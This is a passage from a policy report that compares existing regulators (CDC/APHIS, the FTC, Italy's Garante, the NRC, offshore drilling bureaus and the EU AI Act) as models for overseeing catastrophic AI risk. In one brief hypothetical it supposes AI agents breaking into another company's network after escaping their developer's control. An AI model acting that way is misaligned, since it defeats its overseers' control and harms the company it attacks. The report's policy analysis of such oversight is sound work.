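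These replies are fairly persuasive for the Select Agent Program. Its conflict of interest affects a minority of laboratories, and CDC and APHIS can inspect each other's. A separate agency would also need to recruit from the same small pool of specialists. The replies are much less persuasive as a case for letting funders review the risky research they fund, because funders have a conflict of interest with every grant.

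An existing agency can also offer much of the independence that reformers want, if it has no stake in the research. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, for example, oversees pathogen laboratories. It also regulates ordinary workplaces, and funding biomedical research is not its main business. OSHA and EPA are in a similar position with chemical plants. Such an agency would still need legal authority over private laboratories, as would a new one.

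### Both programmes on the five measures

| | Select Agent Program | Review tied to research funding |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Strong, including over private laboratories | Strong over recipients, weak over others |
| Capacity | Expert but overstretched | Unproven under the new system |
| Priority | High for security, lower for safety | Uneven, and dependent on politics |
| Fit | Clear but narrow | Broad but vague |
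| Durability | High | Low |

The Select Agent Program and NIH differ in authority because their legal bases differ. Possessing a select agent without registration is illegal regardless of who funds the research, whereas NIH's strongest sanction is to withdraw its funding. The Select Agent Program is therefore the better model for giving an existing agency power over private AI developers.

The program's *capacity* is modest for its workload. CDC and APHIS spent about $26.5 million on it in fiscal 2016, or roughly $96,000 for each of the 276 laboratories then registered. Heavy workloads delayed inspection reports, and APHIS once asked a specialist in physical security to inspect ventilation systems, according to The Express Tribune. CDC and APHIS have since introduced joint training for inspectors. The new review body for risky research needs experts in fields from microbiology to law enforcement,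 and agencies had only 90 days to establish it.

Neither programme has handled *priority* well. The Select Agent Program focused on bioterrorism, the threat Congress had in mind in 2002, and paid less attention to accidents. At NIH, safety review competed with the agency's main purpose of supporting research until 2025, when the White House made the review so urgent that NIH halted tuberculosis research.

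Combining the two approaches would probably *fit* the hazard best. A list could settle the obvious cases, while a reviewer could add unlisted work that met a general test of danger and give researchers a binding answer before they began. The 2026 policy has the general test, but researchers must apply it first, at their own risk. The policy also exempts most purely computational research, including using software to design new biological agents, although the White House will convene a group to monitor advances in AI and biology.

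The Select Agent Program's basic powers have been *durable*, lasting since 2002 under several presidents. By contrast, one executive order stopped the 2024 research policy the day before it was due to take effect, largely wasting institutions' preparations. A later president could revise the DNA screening policy just as easily, and NIST's work on it depends on available funding. Funding conditions are useful while Congress debates a law but are a poor permanent substitute for one.

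## Privacy: consumer and data protection regulators that took on AI

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) became the country's main privacy regulator largely on its own initiative, whereas Congress gave the agencies that oversee chemical plants and pathogen laboratories their duties by law. In the late 1990s, the FTC began applying an old power over unfair and deceptive business practices to how companies handled personal data. This was conversion, the reuse of unchanged rules for a new purpose. Layering soon followed as Congress passed privacy laws for particular kinds of data. The FTC later used the same power against AI companies. In Europe, Italy's privacy regulator acted against ChatGPT in March 2023, before the EU had a law on AI.

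### How the FTC took on privacy

Congress created the FTC in 1914 to protect competition, and in 1938 let it act against "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" that harm consumers. When people began to shop online in the 1990s, few laws limited what websites could do with their data. *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (Solove and Hartzog, 2014) describes how lawsuits also failed to limit how companies used personal data. Courts rejected claims against a credit card company that sold cardholders' names and an advertising firm that tracked people's browsing. Passengers who sued airlines for giving their records to the government lost mainly because they could not prove damages.

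Meanwhile, companies were publishing privacy policies, partly to persuade politicians that the industry could regulate itself. Only 2 per cent of websites had a privacy notice in 1998, but nearly all the most popular commercial sites had one by 2001. If a company promised not to share its customers' data and then shared it, the FTC could treat the promise as deceptive. The FTC settled its first internet privacy case, against the web host GeoCities, in 1998.

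Companies could accept this approach because the FTC mostly held them to rules they had written themselves. But a company that made no promises could not be charged with breaking them. The FTC partly closed this gap by also bringing cases over "unfair" practices, which do not require a broken promise. Congress gave the FTC additional powers over children's data in 1998 and financial data in 1999. In 2000 the FTC also took on enforcement of an agreement that let American companies receive personal data from the EU.

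### Settlements as a kind of case law

When FTC staff find a likely violation, they draft a complaint and a proposed order. The company usually accepts an order without admitting wrongdoing. The order bans the practice and often requires a privacy programme with regular outside assessments. Solove and Hartzog reviewed 154 privacy complaints and found that all but six were settled. In 86 cases, some of the terms lasted 20 years.

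A settlement legally binds only the company that signs it, but privacy lawyers study each one to learn what the FTC will accept. Solove and Hartzog therefore compare the settlements to common law, the rules that judges develop case by case. Early settlements mostly dealt with broken promises. Later ones set more specific standards, drew on good industry practice and held some companies responsible for helping others break the rules.

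Critics said the FTC's reliance on settlements made its standards unpredictable, since companies might learn of a standard only when the FTC accused them of violating it. Solove and Hartzog reply that the standards developed gradually and in a consistent direction. That is fairly convincing for large companies with specialist lawyers, but less so for small ones. The reliance on settlements also meant judges rarely tested the limits of the FTC's power.

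### Three court rulings

The FTC won an important test case in the Third Circuit, *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015). Hackers had broken into the hotel company's systems three times and stolen the payment details of more than 619,000 customers. The FTC alleged that Wyndham had let hotels store card numbers in readable text, and that one hotel's system used "micros" as both user name and password.

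Wyndham argued that a business does not treat its customers unfairly when it is itself a victim of crime. The appeals court disagreed, because a company can be liable for crimes it could have foreseen. The court also noted that the law covers practices that are "likely to cause" injury, so the FTC does not have to wait for harm. Both points could help a regulator stop a developer from releasing a model that criminals were likely to misuse.

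In *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit struck down an FTC order requiring a cancer-testing laboratory to maintain a "reasonably designed" security programme. A file-sharing program on a computer at the laboratory had exposed the details of 9,300 people. The judges assumed that careless security could be unfair, but rejected the order because it did not tell the laboratory to stop any specific unfair practice. Bloomberg Law's *In Bellwether Data Security Case, 11th Cir. Rejects FTC Order* (2018) quotes the court as saying that the order said "precious little" about how to carry out the overhaul it demanded. An order that told an AI developer to run a "reasonable" safety programme could fail for the same reason.

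The ruling also recounts how the FTC stretched its power too far in 1978, when it tried to ban all advertising to children, partly on the ground that such advertising was immoral. Congress blocked the rules and refused to fund the agency, which shut down for several days. The FTC then agreed to focus on injury to consumers, and in 1994 Congress wrote a three-part test into law. Under that test, a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and the benefits do not outweigh it.

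In *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the FTC cannot recover money under a provision that lets it go straight to court for an injunction. A lower court had used the provision to order a payday lender to pay $1.27 billion. According to the Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the provision had been the FTC's main way to obtain money for first-time violations. The FTC can still use it to stop a practice, but usually has to go through a slower administrative process before it can seek money.

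### Repeat offences and a small staff

The FTC usually cannot use its general power to fine a company for a first offence, but it can seek penalties if the company breaks an earlier order. In 2012 Google agreed to pay $22.5 million over such a breach, the largest privacy penalty in the FTC's history at the time. The penalty equalled about five hours of Google's revenue, which was $37.9 billion the year before.

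Facebook's penalty was much larger. In 2012 it settled FTC claims that it had misled users about their privacy, under an order that required regular outside assessments. After the 2018 Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained data on millions of users, the FTC concluded that Facebook had broken the order by again misleading users about their control over their data. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9 per cent of its previous year's revenue, and to accept closer supervision. The order made this penalty possible but did not prevent the violations. A system that relies on penalties for repeat offences is poorly suited to catastrophic risk, because the first offence may cause the catastrophe.

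The FTC has also had few people for this work. Solove and Hartzog counted about 45 staff in its privacy division, although others sometimes helped. In 2019 the FTC's chairman told Congress that about 40 employees worked full-time on privacy and data security, compared with about 500 at Britain's data protection regulator and 110 at Ireland's. The comparison somewhat overstates the gap because the British office also handles requests for government information, but the FTC was overseeing a far larger economy.

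### From privacy to AI

In September 2024 the FTC announced cases against five companies in a sweep it called Operation AI Comply. According to Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*, three of the cases involved deceptive business opportunities, a familiar kind of fraud. Another was against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer.

The case against Rytr went further, because it concerned what customers might do with an AI tool. Rytr sold a writing assistant that could produce detailed customer reviews from very little information. The FTC alleged that this feature gave people the means to deceive consumers, and in December 2024 it approved an order banning Rytr from offering it.

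A year later the FTC cancelled its order against Rytr. The White House's AI Action Plan had told the agency to review past orders and, where appropriate, seek to change or cancel those that unduly burdened AI innovation. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes the reversal as the FTC's first action under the plan. Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025) reports that only two of the commission's five seats were filled, both by Republicans.

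The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* also gives legal reasons. The original complaint did not allege that anyone had published a false review written with the tool, or that Rytr knew or should have known of such use. The tool also had legitimate uses, such as drafting genuine reviews. The commissioners argued that the theory against Rytr would also condemn the makers of pencils and printers. The political pressure is obvious, but the complaint was weak on evidence of injury. Law firm Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* (2025) concludes that the FTC will now want evidence of consumer harm before it calls an AI product unfair.

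The FTC has continued to pursue false claims about AI. In 2025, for example, it took action against Workado, which advertised its AI-text detector as 98 per cent accurate when tests found it was 53 per cent accurate on general text. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. The FTC can do such studies without accusing anyone of breaking the law. It could presumably use the same power to ask developers how they test for dangerous capabilities, at least where those capabilities affect their commercial products.

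Opponents of AI regulation can also use the FTC's existing power over deception. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the FTC to explain by March 2026 when the federal ban on deception overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs. A power that Congress created to protect consumers could thus be used against state AI rules without any change to its wording.

### A dangerous model, honestly described

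If a developer released a model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, and openly said so, the FTC could not call this deceptive, because the developer would have misled nobody. The FTC would have a better case if the developer falsely claimed to have safeguards and the claim was likely to affect customers' decisions. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. These could give the FTC more promises to enforce, as privacy policies once did, although a cautious developer could promise very little.

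The FTC would therefore have to show that the release was unfair. Part of the test would be easy to meet, since ordinary people cannot reasonably avoid a pandemic. Most victims would not be the developer's customers, but that might not matter. Solove and Hartzog cite an appeals court ruling that upheld the FTC's action against Accusearch, a company that sold other people's confidential phone records. Under the *Wyndham* ruling, the developer could not escape liability just because a criminal had misused the model, especially if its own tests had shown the danger.

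Showing that injury was likely would be harder. In LabMD, the FTC argued that a small chance of a very large injury could be enough. The Eleventh Circuit doubted this in 2016, when it suspended the FTC's order while the case continued, and its final ruling did not settle the question. If "likely" excludes improbable events, the law leaves out much of what people mean by catastrophic risk.

The FTC would also have to weigh the danger against the benefits of a model that millions of people might use lawfully. It would do better to challenge the lack of a particular safeguard than the whole release, because omitting a cheap, effective safeguard has few benefits. A specific complaint would also make it easier to write an order that satisfied the *LabMD* ruling.

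The FTC could probably act against a developer that knew serious harm was likely and refused an obvious precaution. It would struggle to act on a small or uncertain chance of disaster, or on a model that a developer used only internally. The Rytr decision suggests that the current commissioners would be reluctant to try.

### Italy's case against ChatGPT

European regulators started with a broader law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers most handling of personal data, whatever the technology. Each EU country has an independent authority to enforce it. Italy's is called the Garante.

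On 20 March 2023, a data breach let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026). Ten days later the Garante ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy, as IRIS Legal Observations reported.

The Garante's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) shows that, beyond the breach, the regulator was concerned about OpenAI's use of personal data for training, false statements by ChatGPT about real people, and the lack of any age check on a service meant for users over 13. According to the Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023), the regulator offered in April 2023 to lift the restriction if OpenAI explained how it used personal data, respected people's rights over that data and identified a legal basis for using it. OpenAI made changes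 and restored the service at the end of the month.

In November 2024 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it a year later (Cross-Border Data Forum, *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*, 2026). The court considered only whether Italy was the right country to punish OpenAI, not whether the company had broken the law.

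Under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its main EU office normally leads cross-border cases. OpenAI had no EU office when it launched ChatGPT, so any national authority could act. In February 2024, Ireland's regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU establishment. Italy's Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended before then. According to law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), the Court of Rome held that the Garante should have sent the case to Ireland, as other national authorities had done with theirs.

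The Irish regulator may still take up the alleged violations. The Cross-Border Data Forum article describes them as hard to dispute, although it questions the size of the fine. A single lead regulator spares companies from conflicting decisions in different countries, but the ruling shows that a developer can move a case away from a strict regulator by opening an office in another country.

### Recasting a risk in the host's own terms

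The Garante found real problems with ChatGPT, but data protection law already recognised all of them. A developer could fix them by training only on lawfully obtained data, checking users' ages and preventing false statements about individuals. These changes would not necessarily make the model any less able to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

An agency's staff are trained to look for the harms named in its statute, and it has to connect a new hazard to one of them before it can act. It therefore recasts the hazard in its own terms, and its remedy addresses that harm, which may be only a small part of the hazard. For example, if AI agents broke into another company's network, a privacy regulator could investigate any leak of personal data, but it would have much less reason to ask why the agents had escaped their developer's control.

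The best argument for using privacy and consumer law is that it already existed. The Garante restricted ChatGPT four months after its launch, sooner than any legislature could realistically have written and passed a suitable law. The FTC could also act against false claims about AI without waiting for Congress. Both regulators dealt with harms many people were already experiencing, which a new agency concerned only with catastrophes might have ignored.

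Politicians may mistake this activity for oversight of all AI risks. Solove and Hartzog describe how self-regulation, backed by the FTC, helped the internet industry avoid broader privacy laws in the 1990s. Well-publicised AI cases could have a similar effect, even if none concerned catastrophic risk. Consumer and privacy regulators are therefore most useful if legislators treat them as one part of AI oversight and assign the remaining risks to other bodies.

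### The privacy route on the five measures

These regulators have *authority* over many companies but only a few kinds of hazard. The FTC can investigate most businesses and seek court orders, but it has no general power to approve models before release. European authorities can restrict the use of personal data and impose fines of up to 4 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. Italy's order had a large effect because ChatGPT could hardly operate without processing its users' data.

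*Capacity* is limited, especially at the FTC. Both kinds of regulator have experience investigating technology companies, but they would need different experts to judge whether a model could help someone make a weapon. The rule on lead authorities also gives Ireland's regulator a heavy workload, because many large technology companies have their EU headquarters there.

Privacy has high *priority* in Europe, where the authorities exist to protect personal data. At the FTC, privacy competes with fraud and antitrust for attention, and the AI Action Plan has added a concern about burdening AI companies. None of these regulators has a distinct duty to address catastrophic risk.

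*Fit* is good for false advertising, misuse of personal data and some harms to children, but poor for dangerous capabilities and loss of control, which may involve neither a misled consumer nor personal data.

*Durability* is high for the underlying laws but lower for regulators' actions under them. The FTC's consumer protection power dates from 1938, yet its order against Rytr lasted just over a year. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the commission's two Democratic members, although the statute allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. European authorities have stronger protection from political control, but Italy still lost its fine over a question of jurisdiction. Congress never specifically told the FTC to oversee AI models, so the commissioners can largely stop doing so without a change in the law.

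## Nuclear power and offshore drilling: what happened when mandates were split

When an agency's duties conflict, the obvious remedy is to divide them between separate bodies. The United States has tried this in two dangerous industries. In 1974 Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In 2010 the Interior Department began dividing the Minerals Management Service (MMS), which leased offshore oilfields, collected the government's share of the revenue and regulated drilling safety. The nuclear regulator still exists, though the White House now wants it to approve reactors faster. The Interior Department reversed much of the offshore split in July 2026.

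### A promoter that also judged safety

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made civilian nuclear power a national goal. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to persuade companies to build reactors and decide whether those reactors were safe, while also developing and testing nuclear weapons. According to a history from its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), weapons and promotion took up most of the AEC's attention and resources.

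The conflict was already visible in 1956, when a group of companies applied to build a plant in Michigan with a fast breeder reactor, which makes more fuel than it uses. The AEC's expert advisory committee on reactor safety had doubts about the design. While AEC staff were still reviewing the application, the agency's chairman told Congress he planned to attend the ground-breaking ceremony. The AEC then approved construction by three votes to one, on condition that the companies settle the safety questions before running the reactor.

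Another NRC history explains that officials found it easier to assume that someone would solve the safety problems than that companies would build reactors. New reactors were visible signs of progress, while safety was largely a matter of judgement. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts this imbalance.

Congressional staff considered splitting the AEC but advised against it, mainly because they thought an agency that only regulated would struggle to recruit qualified people. In 1957 Congress instead gave the advisory committee a basis in law, made its reports on licence applications public and required a public hearing on every reactor.

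### The cooling tests and the split

Reactor orders boomed in the late 1960s. Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600 per cent and its regulatory staff by only 50 per cent, so each employee had nearly five times as much work. The reactors also became much larger. Experts began to worry that if one lost its cooling water, the core could melt through the building meant to contain the radiation. Preventing this depended on an emergency system that would flood the core with water, and the AEC had barely tested it. The AEC had planned a test reactor in Idaho but diverted money from it to fast breeder reactors, despite complaints from its safety staff.

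In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran preliminary tests in which they heated a model core electrically, let the cooling water escape through a break and then injected emergency water. About 90 per cent of the emergency water flowed out through the same break without reaching the core. The model core was nine inches long, compared with 144 inches for a real one, and the model differed from a power reactor in other ways. The tests therefore did not show that real emergency cooling systems would fail, but they cast doubt on the calculations behind those systems.

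The AEC tried to keep the results from the public and even from its congressional oversight committee. In June 1971 it hurried out interim requirements, which critics, including some scientists at its own laboratories, found inadequate. The AEC then held hearings that lasted 135 days and led to small but important revisions. In July 1971 a federal court ruled that the AEC had made "a mockery" of the National Environmental Policy Act by taking too narrow a view of its duty to study the effects of nuclear plants.

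Critics of the AEC wanted to split it because its duties conflicted. President Nixon, responding to the oil embargo of 1973–74, wanted an agency that could concentrate on licensing and presumably do it faster. The Energy Reorganization Act of October 1974 served both aims. The NRC took over regulation in January 1975, and research and development went to a new agency that became part of the Department of Energy in 1977 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025).

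### Two complaints about the new regulator

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission made the final decisions on safety, so officials responsible for promoting reactors could no longer overrule it. But it inherited much of the Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory work and outlook.

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the signs and reduced the flow of emergency cooling water, and about half the core melted. The containment building held and very little radiation escaped.

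The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* called for fundamental changes in the NRC's organisation, practices and, "above all", attitudes. It also found that some of the old promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC. The plant's training programme had met the NRC's standards, but according to Time's *Energy*, the commission considered those standards "shallow". Similar malfunctions had happened at other plants, but nobody had collected the information and passed it on.

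Separation had not corrected these faults. The NRC corrected them only after the accident, when it set up an office to study operating data, stationed at least two inspectors at every plant and tightened its rules on training. Any office that receives reports of AI incidents will likewise need staff to look for patterns in them, because the reports are of little use otherwise.

Other critics think the NRC became too cautious. Devanney argues in *TMI Lessons* that reorganising the NRC could not align its goals with society's need for cheap, clean electricity at a tolerable risk. This is a serious objection to single-purpose agencies, because people blame a safety regulator for an accident but rarely for a plant that nobody built. If a utility burns coal instead, the air pollution is not the regulator's responsibility.

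The NRC was only part of the reason construction stopped. Utilities placed their last orders of that era in 1978, before the Three Mile Island accident. Licensing had already slowed under the AEC, from about a year for a construction permit in 1965 to more than 18 months in 1970. The NRC approved more than 40 reactors in the nine years from August 1980. The Shoreham plant on Long Island, one of the most famous failures, never entered full operation because New York State refused to help with emergency planning and then reached a settlement with the owner. Still, according to the NRC history, complex licensing seemed to be a major deterrent to new plants.

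### Speed returns to the mission

In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, which told the NRC to add efficiency to its mission statement. In May 2025 President Trump's Executive Order 14300 set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors. According to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*, the order directed the NRC to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power. The NRC responded with a series of rule changes, including a 553-page proposal to overhaul licensing (Patel 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*).

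Some of these changes speed up the process without lowering the safety requirements that applicants must meet. Under a rule finalised in October 2026, hearings on disputed applications will start before the staff finish their technical review, and most should end in about a year (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases*, 2026).

Another rule lets companies support their applications with test data from demonstration reactors that the Energy or War Department has built. The Energy Department inherited the AEC's promotional work, so the rule partly reconnects the two halves of the old agency. But applicants must explain how their reactor differs from the demonstration model, and the NRC still makes its own safety evaluation, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026).

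A change to the advisory committee is more worrying. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the committee will concentrate on novel designs and important safety issues. The committee questioned the Michigan reactor in 1956 and first raised the alarm about core melting in the 1960s. The core-melting danger came from enlarging familiar designs, which reviewers looking for novelty could easily miss. The new rule still lets the committee examine "emerging safety issues", but the effect will depend heavily on who decides what counts as one.

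### The agency behind the Gulf spill

The MMS was itself created to remedy neglect. Until 1982 the US Geological Survey collected royalties, the government's share of income from oil and gas on public land. The work had low status in a scientific agency, and a commission accused the Survey of losing hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Interior Secretary James Watt moved the task to the new MMS, along with offshore leasing and safety. GAO and the House Appropriations Committee supported the consolidation because splitting offshore work between two agencies had led to duplication and disputes over authority.

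On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig, which BP had leased, killed 11 workers. About 4.9 million barrels of oil then flowed into the Gulf of Mexico. The standard explanation is that the MMS regulated lightly because more drilling meant more leases and more revenue. Interior Secretary Ken Salazar said he was breaking up the agency because its missions conflicted, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011).

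Oversight had been lax. The Denver Post's *Tracking down Minerals Management Service's dysfunctional history of drilling oversight* (2010) reported that the MMS had accepted a BP spill plan that listed walruses among the Gulf's wildlife and did not discuss how to stop a deepwater blowout. Six years earlier, a consultant had warned that the device for sealing a blown-out well might not work in deep water, but the MMS required no changes.

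Carrigan challenged this explanation in *Structured to Fail?* and details the case in a chapter called *Reform in Real Time*. From the start, the MMS had kept revenue collection separate from the regulation of rigs. Its accountants worked in Colorado, while most of its engineers and inspectors worked in Louisiana. In a notorious 2008 scandal, staff in the revenue division accepted gifts from oil companies, and two had sexual relationships with industry contacts. The scandal did not involve the people who regulated rigs.

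Carrigan points to politics instead. In 1995 Congress waived royalties on many deepwater leases, although the technology to drill there safely did not yet exist. Between 1982 and 1995, the MMS testified at 22 congressional hearings that dealt substantially with regulation. In the next 14 years it testified at only one, which was mostly about drilling on land. Offshore operations had spilled only about 121,000 barrels in the 35 years before the disaster, so politicians saw little reason to worry. *Why Agencies Fail*, a political scientist's post about the spill, similarly argues that the MMS sped up permits because members of Congress from the Gulf region expected it to.

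Carrigan's argument is convincing on revenue collection but weaker on leasing, because the leasing and safety staff worked closely together in one division. Political pressure and conflicting duties can also reinforce each other. Congress rewarded the MMS for one duty and ignored another, which is the situation Biber describes. A separate safety agency would have faced the same uninterested Congress, but it would not have had leasing targets to meet.

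### A split that changed little

The revenue office became independent in October 2010. Separating leasing from safety took another year, because a task force found 49 points where the two depended on each other. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management then handled leasing, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement handled safety. GAO found in 2012 that the two bureaus still shared a computer system and an office in New Orleans, and officials expected work to continue much as before. In 2016 GAO reported that the safety bureau's own restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement.

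New rules and money probably mattered more than separating leasing from safety. The Obama administration asked for an extra $91 million for offshore oversight in 2011, including $25 million from inspection fees. In October 2010 the government required oil companies to adopt safety management plans, which an industry body had previously only recommended. The MMS had started work on such a rule in 2006, but the plans did not become compulsory until after the spill. The rule came out a year before leasing and safety were separated, so the separation cannot explain it.

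Carrigan calls the breakup largely symbolic but argues that a symbolic reform has the benefit of not committing the country to policies that the public will soon stop wanting. In a Gallup poll a month after the spill began, Americans favoured environmental protection over energy production by 16 percentage points. By the following March, they favoured production by nine points. This is a fair warning against hasty laws, but Carrigan treats fading attention as a considered judgement, and the loss of attention did not make another blowout less likely.

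On 10 July 2026 the Interior Department merged the two offshore bureaus into a Marine Minerals Administration and left the revenue office separate. The order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, criticizes the duplication of managers and computer systems, so the bureaus had evidently become more separate since 2012. It also attributes the disaster to companies' operational failures rather than to the structure of the MMS, but a safety regulator's job is to catch such failures. NRDC's *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster* reports that an independent commission had found that combining leasing with safety oversight created dangerous conflicts of interest.

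An energy lawyer quoted in Holland & Knight's *In the Headlines* (2026) says the merger is a long-discussed efficiency measure and did not result from industry pressure. Senior Democrats have asked GAO to investigate whether it will weaken oversight, according to *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (2026), from Rep. Jared Huffman's office. The order keeps the existing safety rules and requires a report on improvements to inspections within a year. But it also directs the new agency to advance the president's "energy dominance" policy, so one director must again weigh production against safety.

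### What separation buys and what it costs

Splitting an agency's mandate mainly determines who makes the final decisions. Before 1975, the AEC could take money from safety tests and spend it on breeder reactors. Afterwards, the breeder programme belonged to another agency with its own budget. The change was much smaller in offshore drilling because the two bureaus continued to work almost as a single agency.

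A new agency does not automatically have better experts or more money, as Three Mile Island and GAO's 2016 findings show. It is also still subject to political pressure. By 2012 President Obama was opening most of the known offshore oil and gas resources to drilling, and the White House now sets deadlines for the nuclear regulator.

The drawbacks of splitting a mandate are easy to underestimate. Nearly two decades passed between the first serious discussion of splitting the AEC and the law that did it. Separate offices also find it harder to share information. The MMS's revenue staff in Colorado had trouble getting production data from their offshore colleagues and from the bureau that managed drilling on land, which contributed to decades of poor royalty collection. A dedicated agency is easy for opponents to attack because they can do so without endangering anything else they value. The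 NRC survived an attempt to dismantle it in the early 1980s, and in June 2025 Trump dismissed one of its commissioners.

### Both regulators on the five measures

| | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Offshore safety bureau, 2011–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Very strong, with approval before operation | Strong, with drilling permits and inspections |
| Capacity | Expert, but slow to learn from near misses before 1979 | Better funded after the spill, but weak in investigations |
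| Priority | Safety first, with growing pressure for speed | Safety first until the merger |
| Fit | Good for expected accidents, poorer for others | Better after the rules of 2010 |
| Durability | High for the agency, lower for its independence | Low |

The NRC has the strongest *authority* in the cases so far. A company must convince it that a plant is safe before the plant can operate, whereas the FTC must show that a product is likely to cause harm. This power is one reason some people want a similar regulator for AI. It also makes *capacity* and *fit* more important, because a regulator that must approve every project can delay safe ones if it is short of staff or asks the wrong questions.

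The two splits differed in durability because of their legal form. Congress established the NRC by statute, so a president can pressure it but cannot abolish it alone. Salazar divided the MMS by departmental order. The House passed a bill in July 2010 to put that division into law, but the bill was never enacted. Sixteen years later, another departmental order was enough to reunite leasing and safety.

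## The EU AI Act: rules for general-purpose models added to a product safety law

The European Union's AI Act is the leading case of lawmakers adding catastrophic risk to rules for narrow AI. The European Commission drafted the Act in 2021 to regulate particular uses of AI. The European Parliament and the member states added a chapter on general-purpose models before the Act passed, so both sets of rules took effect as a single statute. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine the developers of these models and order a model off the European market.

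### A law about uses

Under EU product safety law, a manufacturer must show that a product meets certain requirements before selling it, usually by following agreed technical standards. National authorities then check products on the market. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 applied this approach to AI. It sorted uses of AI into four groups, as described in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024). It banned a few uses and placed heavy duties on "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants. For some others it required disclosure that AI was being used, and it left the rest, such as spam filters, alone.

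This works if the developer can say what the product is for. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, so it did not belong in any of the four groups. The Act could have treated a model as high-risk whenever a customer used it for hiring, but the safeguards would have dealt with unfair hiring and done little about the same model's ability to help with a cyberattack.

According to *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, pointed out this gap in August 2021. In November 2021, Slovenia, which then chaired the member states' Council, suggested that general-purpose AI might need separate treatment. France developed the idea in 2022, and by the end of that year the Council had agreed on some duties for general-purpose systems.

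OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and two months later it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. In June 2023 the Parliament proposed tiered rules for the underlying models. General-purpose AI was among the most controversial subjects in the final talks, which ended in December 2023 after a 36-hour session. The Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46.

### What the added chapter requires

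A provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of open-source models have only the last two duties, unless the model poses "systemic risk".

Systemic risk largely overlaps with catastrophic risk. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), it includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control and cyberattacks, but also manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Providers of models with systemic risk must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect their models against theft and tampering.

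The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations, or ten trillion trillion. That is a tenth of California's threshold, so the European rule covers more models. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) notes that the link between computation and capability is weaker because of more efficient training, reinforcement learning and distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's outputs.

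The drafters expected this. *Article 51* requires the Commission to change the threshold when necessary, which it can do without a new law unless the Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. These powers guard against drift better than California's annual recommendation, which the legislature has to act on, but they give developers less certainty. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act turns systemic risk into a legal category that is flexible but uncertain.

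The Act leaves most of the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice, which almost a thousand stakeholders helped to draft. The Commission published the Code in July 2025, and providers can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. More than twenty have signed, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Both must still obey the Act, but they have to show their compliance in some other way.

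### The AI Office and its first months of enforcement

Only the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, enforces the chapter on general-purpose models. The chapter's duties have applied since August 2025, but the Office could not enforce them for the first year. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

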